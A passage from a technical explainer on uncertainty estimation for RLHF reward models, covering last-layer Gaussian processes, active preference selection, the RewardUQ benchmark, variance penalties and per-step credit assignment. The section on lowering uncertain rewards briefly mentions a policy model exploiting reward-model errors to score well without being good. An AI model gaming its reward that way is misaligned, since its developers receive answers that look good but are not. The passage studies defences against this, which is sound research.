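This is a Gaussian process whose kernel is the inner product of learned features, so two answers have correlated rewards if the language model represents them similarly. As in Bıyık and colleagues' method, the likelihood isn't Gaussian, and the posterior comes from a Laplace approximation. Because the approximation covers only the last layer's weights, the matrix it needs has only as many rows and columns as the embedding has dimensions, regardless of the number of comparisons.

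The reward of an answer with embedding z has posterior variance zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is λI plus the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all comparisons. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers. For example, suppose λ = 1 and a person compares answers with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The variance of each answer's reward falls from 1 to 0.67. A third answer with embedding (0.71, 0.71), which resembles both equally, still has variance 1, because the comparison provides no evidence about what the two answers have in common.

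The exact Laplace approximation multiplies each comparison's contribution to H by the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 for a close comparison and less for a clear one. *RewardUQ* leaves out these weights so that updating H takes less computation. Changing λ and rescaling the uncertainty can compensate for a constant factor, but not for weighting close and clear comparisons equally.

A fixed embedding also limits which errors the uncertainty estimates can reflect. If the language model gives a good answer and a subtly wrong one the same embedding, their rewards are identical under every θ, so the posterior assigns probability 1 to the two being equally good.

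#### Choosing which answers to compare

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use this kind of posterior to choose which answers to compare. The language model writes several answers to each prompt. The program draws a random reward function from the posterior and picks the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a second answer by combining two scores, one that is higher for strong answers and one that is higher for pairs whose outcome is uncertain. A parameter α weights the two scores, from 0 for uncertainty alone to 1 for strength alone.

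Their test used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and another reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the trained reward models predicted the judge's preference on new pairs:

| Training comparisons | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, best α | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 0.561 | 0.597 (α = 0.5) | 3 |
| 3,500 | 0.549 | 0.635 (α = 1) | 1 |

Chosen pairs did better than random pairs at all five values of α in both tests. The size of the gain is less certain, because Cercola and colleagues report the best α on the test data, and the larger experiment has only one run. The baseline also got slightly worse with more data, which suggests substantial variation between runs. At α = 1, the posterior variance affects only the choice of the first answer, so the best result may not come from asking about uncertain pairs. Repeating the experiment with the same selection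 rule but without posterior sampling would show how much the uncertainty adds.

Cercola and colleagues also compare their method with a conventional Gaussian process on an artificial optimisation problem. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed 4,000. They attribute such failures to the poor scaling of Gaussian processes, but something in the implementation other than the covariance matrix must have used up the machine's 13 gigabytes of memory. The 650 comparisons involve at most 1,300 different points, and a covariance matrix of that size takes only 14 megabytes.

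#### Which uncertainty estimates work best

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian last layer with three alternatives. Two train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, and the third randomly switches off parts of one model. The comparison covers three training datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 preferences each and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but one of the ensembles beat it on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model mattered more than the method. With a general-purpose language model, the Bayesian last layer did worse than methods that also trained the earlier layers. It did much better when the starting model had already been trained to predict preferences on about 26 million comparisons. This makes sense for a Gaussian process, since the embeddings determine the kernel. If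 the embeddings group answers by topic, the Gaussian process will correlate the rewards of answers on the same topic, even if one is right and the other is wrong.

The ranking depends on how *RewardUQ* scores a method. A prediction counts as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two answers don't overlap. With T correct predictions, of which C are confident, and F incorrect predictions, of which D are confident, the score is

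C / (T + 0.2F) − D / (F + 0.2T)

A model that got 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and was confident about 400 of the correct predictions and 40 of the incorrect ones, would score 0.37. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.40. A model that reports no uncertainty can therefore outscore one whose confident predictions are right 91% of the time. The researchers partly guard against this by first rejecting poorly calibrated settings when they tune each method. They did not test whether better scores lead to better language models after reinforcement learning.

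#### Lowering uncertain rewards

A language model can learn to exploit errors in its reward model and write answers that score well but aren't good. A penalty based on the posterior variance can help by discouraging answers whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives how large this penalty should be.

They imagine an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a cost for moving it away from the posterior. The cost is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The adversary chooses the distribution that makes the expected reward plus this cost as small as possible, and that minimum replaces the answer's reward in training. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the minimum is

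μ − σ² / (2β)

For example, one answer might have a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With β = 0.5, their adjusted rewards are 1.00 and 1.76, so training favours the second answer. With β = 5, they are 1.90 and 1.80, and training favours the first.

RLHF already has a coefficient β that limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both purposes, which leaves developers one fewer setting to tune, though they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. They also show that averaging over the uncertainty differently, without an adversary, gives μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the reward for uncertain answers. Whether uncertainty should raise or lower a reward therefore depends on whether the aim is to explore or to avoid exploiting mistakes, and can't be determined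 from the posterior alone. The argument is theoretical and relies on the variance reflecting how wrong the reward model is.

### From whole answers to reasoning steps

These language-model methods correlate the rewards of whole answers but don't divide a reward among the steps of an answer. *RREDCoT* addresses the problem of dividing the reward, without using a kernel. It notes that a common way to train reasoning models splits the final reward equally among all parts of the reasoning.

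To get meaningful steps, *RREDCoT* first cuts the reasoning at simple markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighbouring segments, starting with those where the model's choice of words was most predictable, until a chosen number of segments remains. To estimate how much each segment changes the expected score, it uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to a reference solution and a reference answer.

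This requires no extra text generation, but it underestimates the value of reasoning that leads to a correct solution unlike the reference. It also gives each segment a single reward with no measure of uncertainty, and similar segments in different attempts don't directly affect each other's rewards. If its kernel could distinguish a correct step from an incorrect one worded almost identically, a Gaussian process over segments would add a measure of uncertainty and let similar segments inform each other's rewards.

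Using the variance as a penalty would also be harder with per-step rewards. In the earlier three-step episode with return 6 and correlation 0.8 between the first two steps, exact conditioning gives posterior variances of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.78. With β = 0.5, Hahami and colleagues' rule would subtract these variances from the three rewards, about 1.4 in total. But the episode's return is known exactly, so the errors in the per-step estimates sum to zero. A penalty on the whole trajectory would therefore have to include the covariances between steps as well as the variances.
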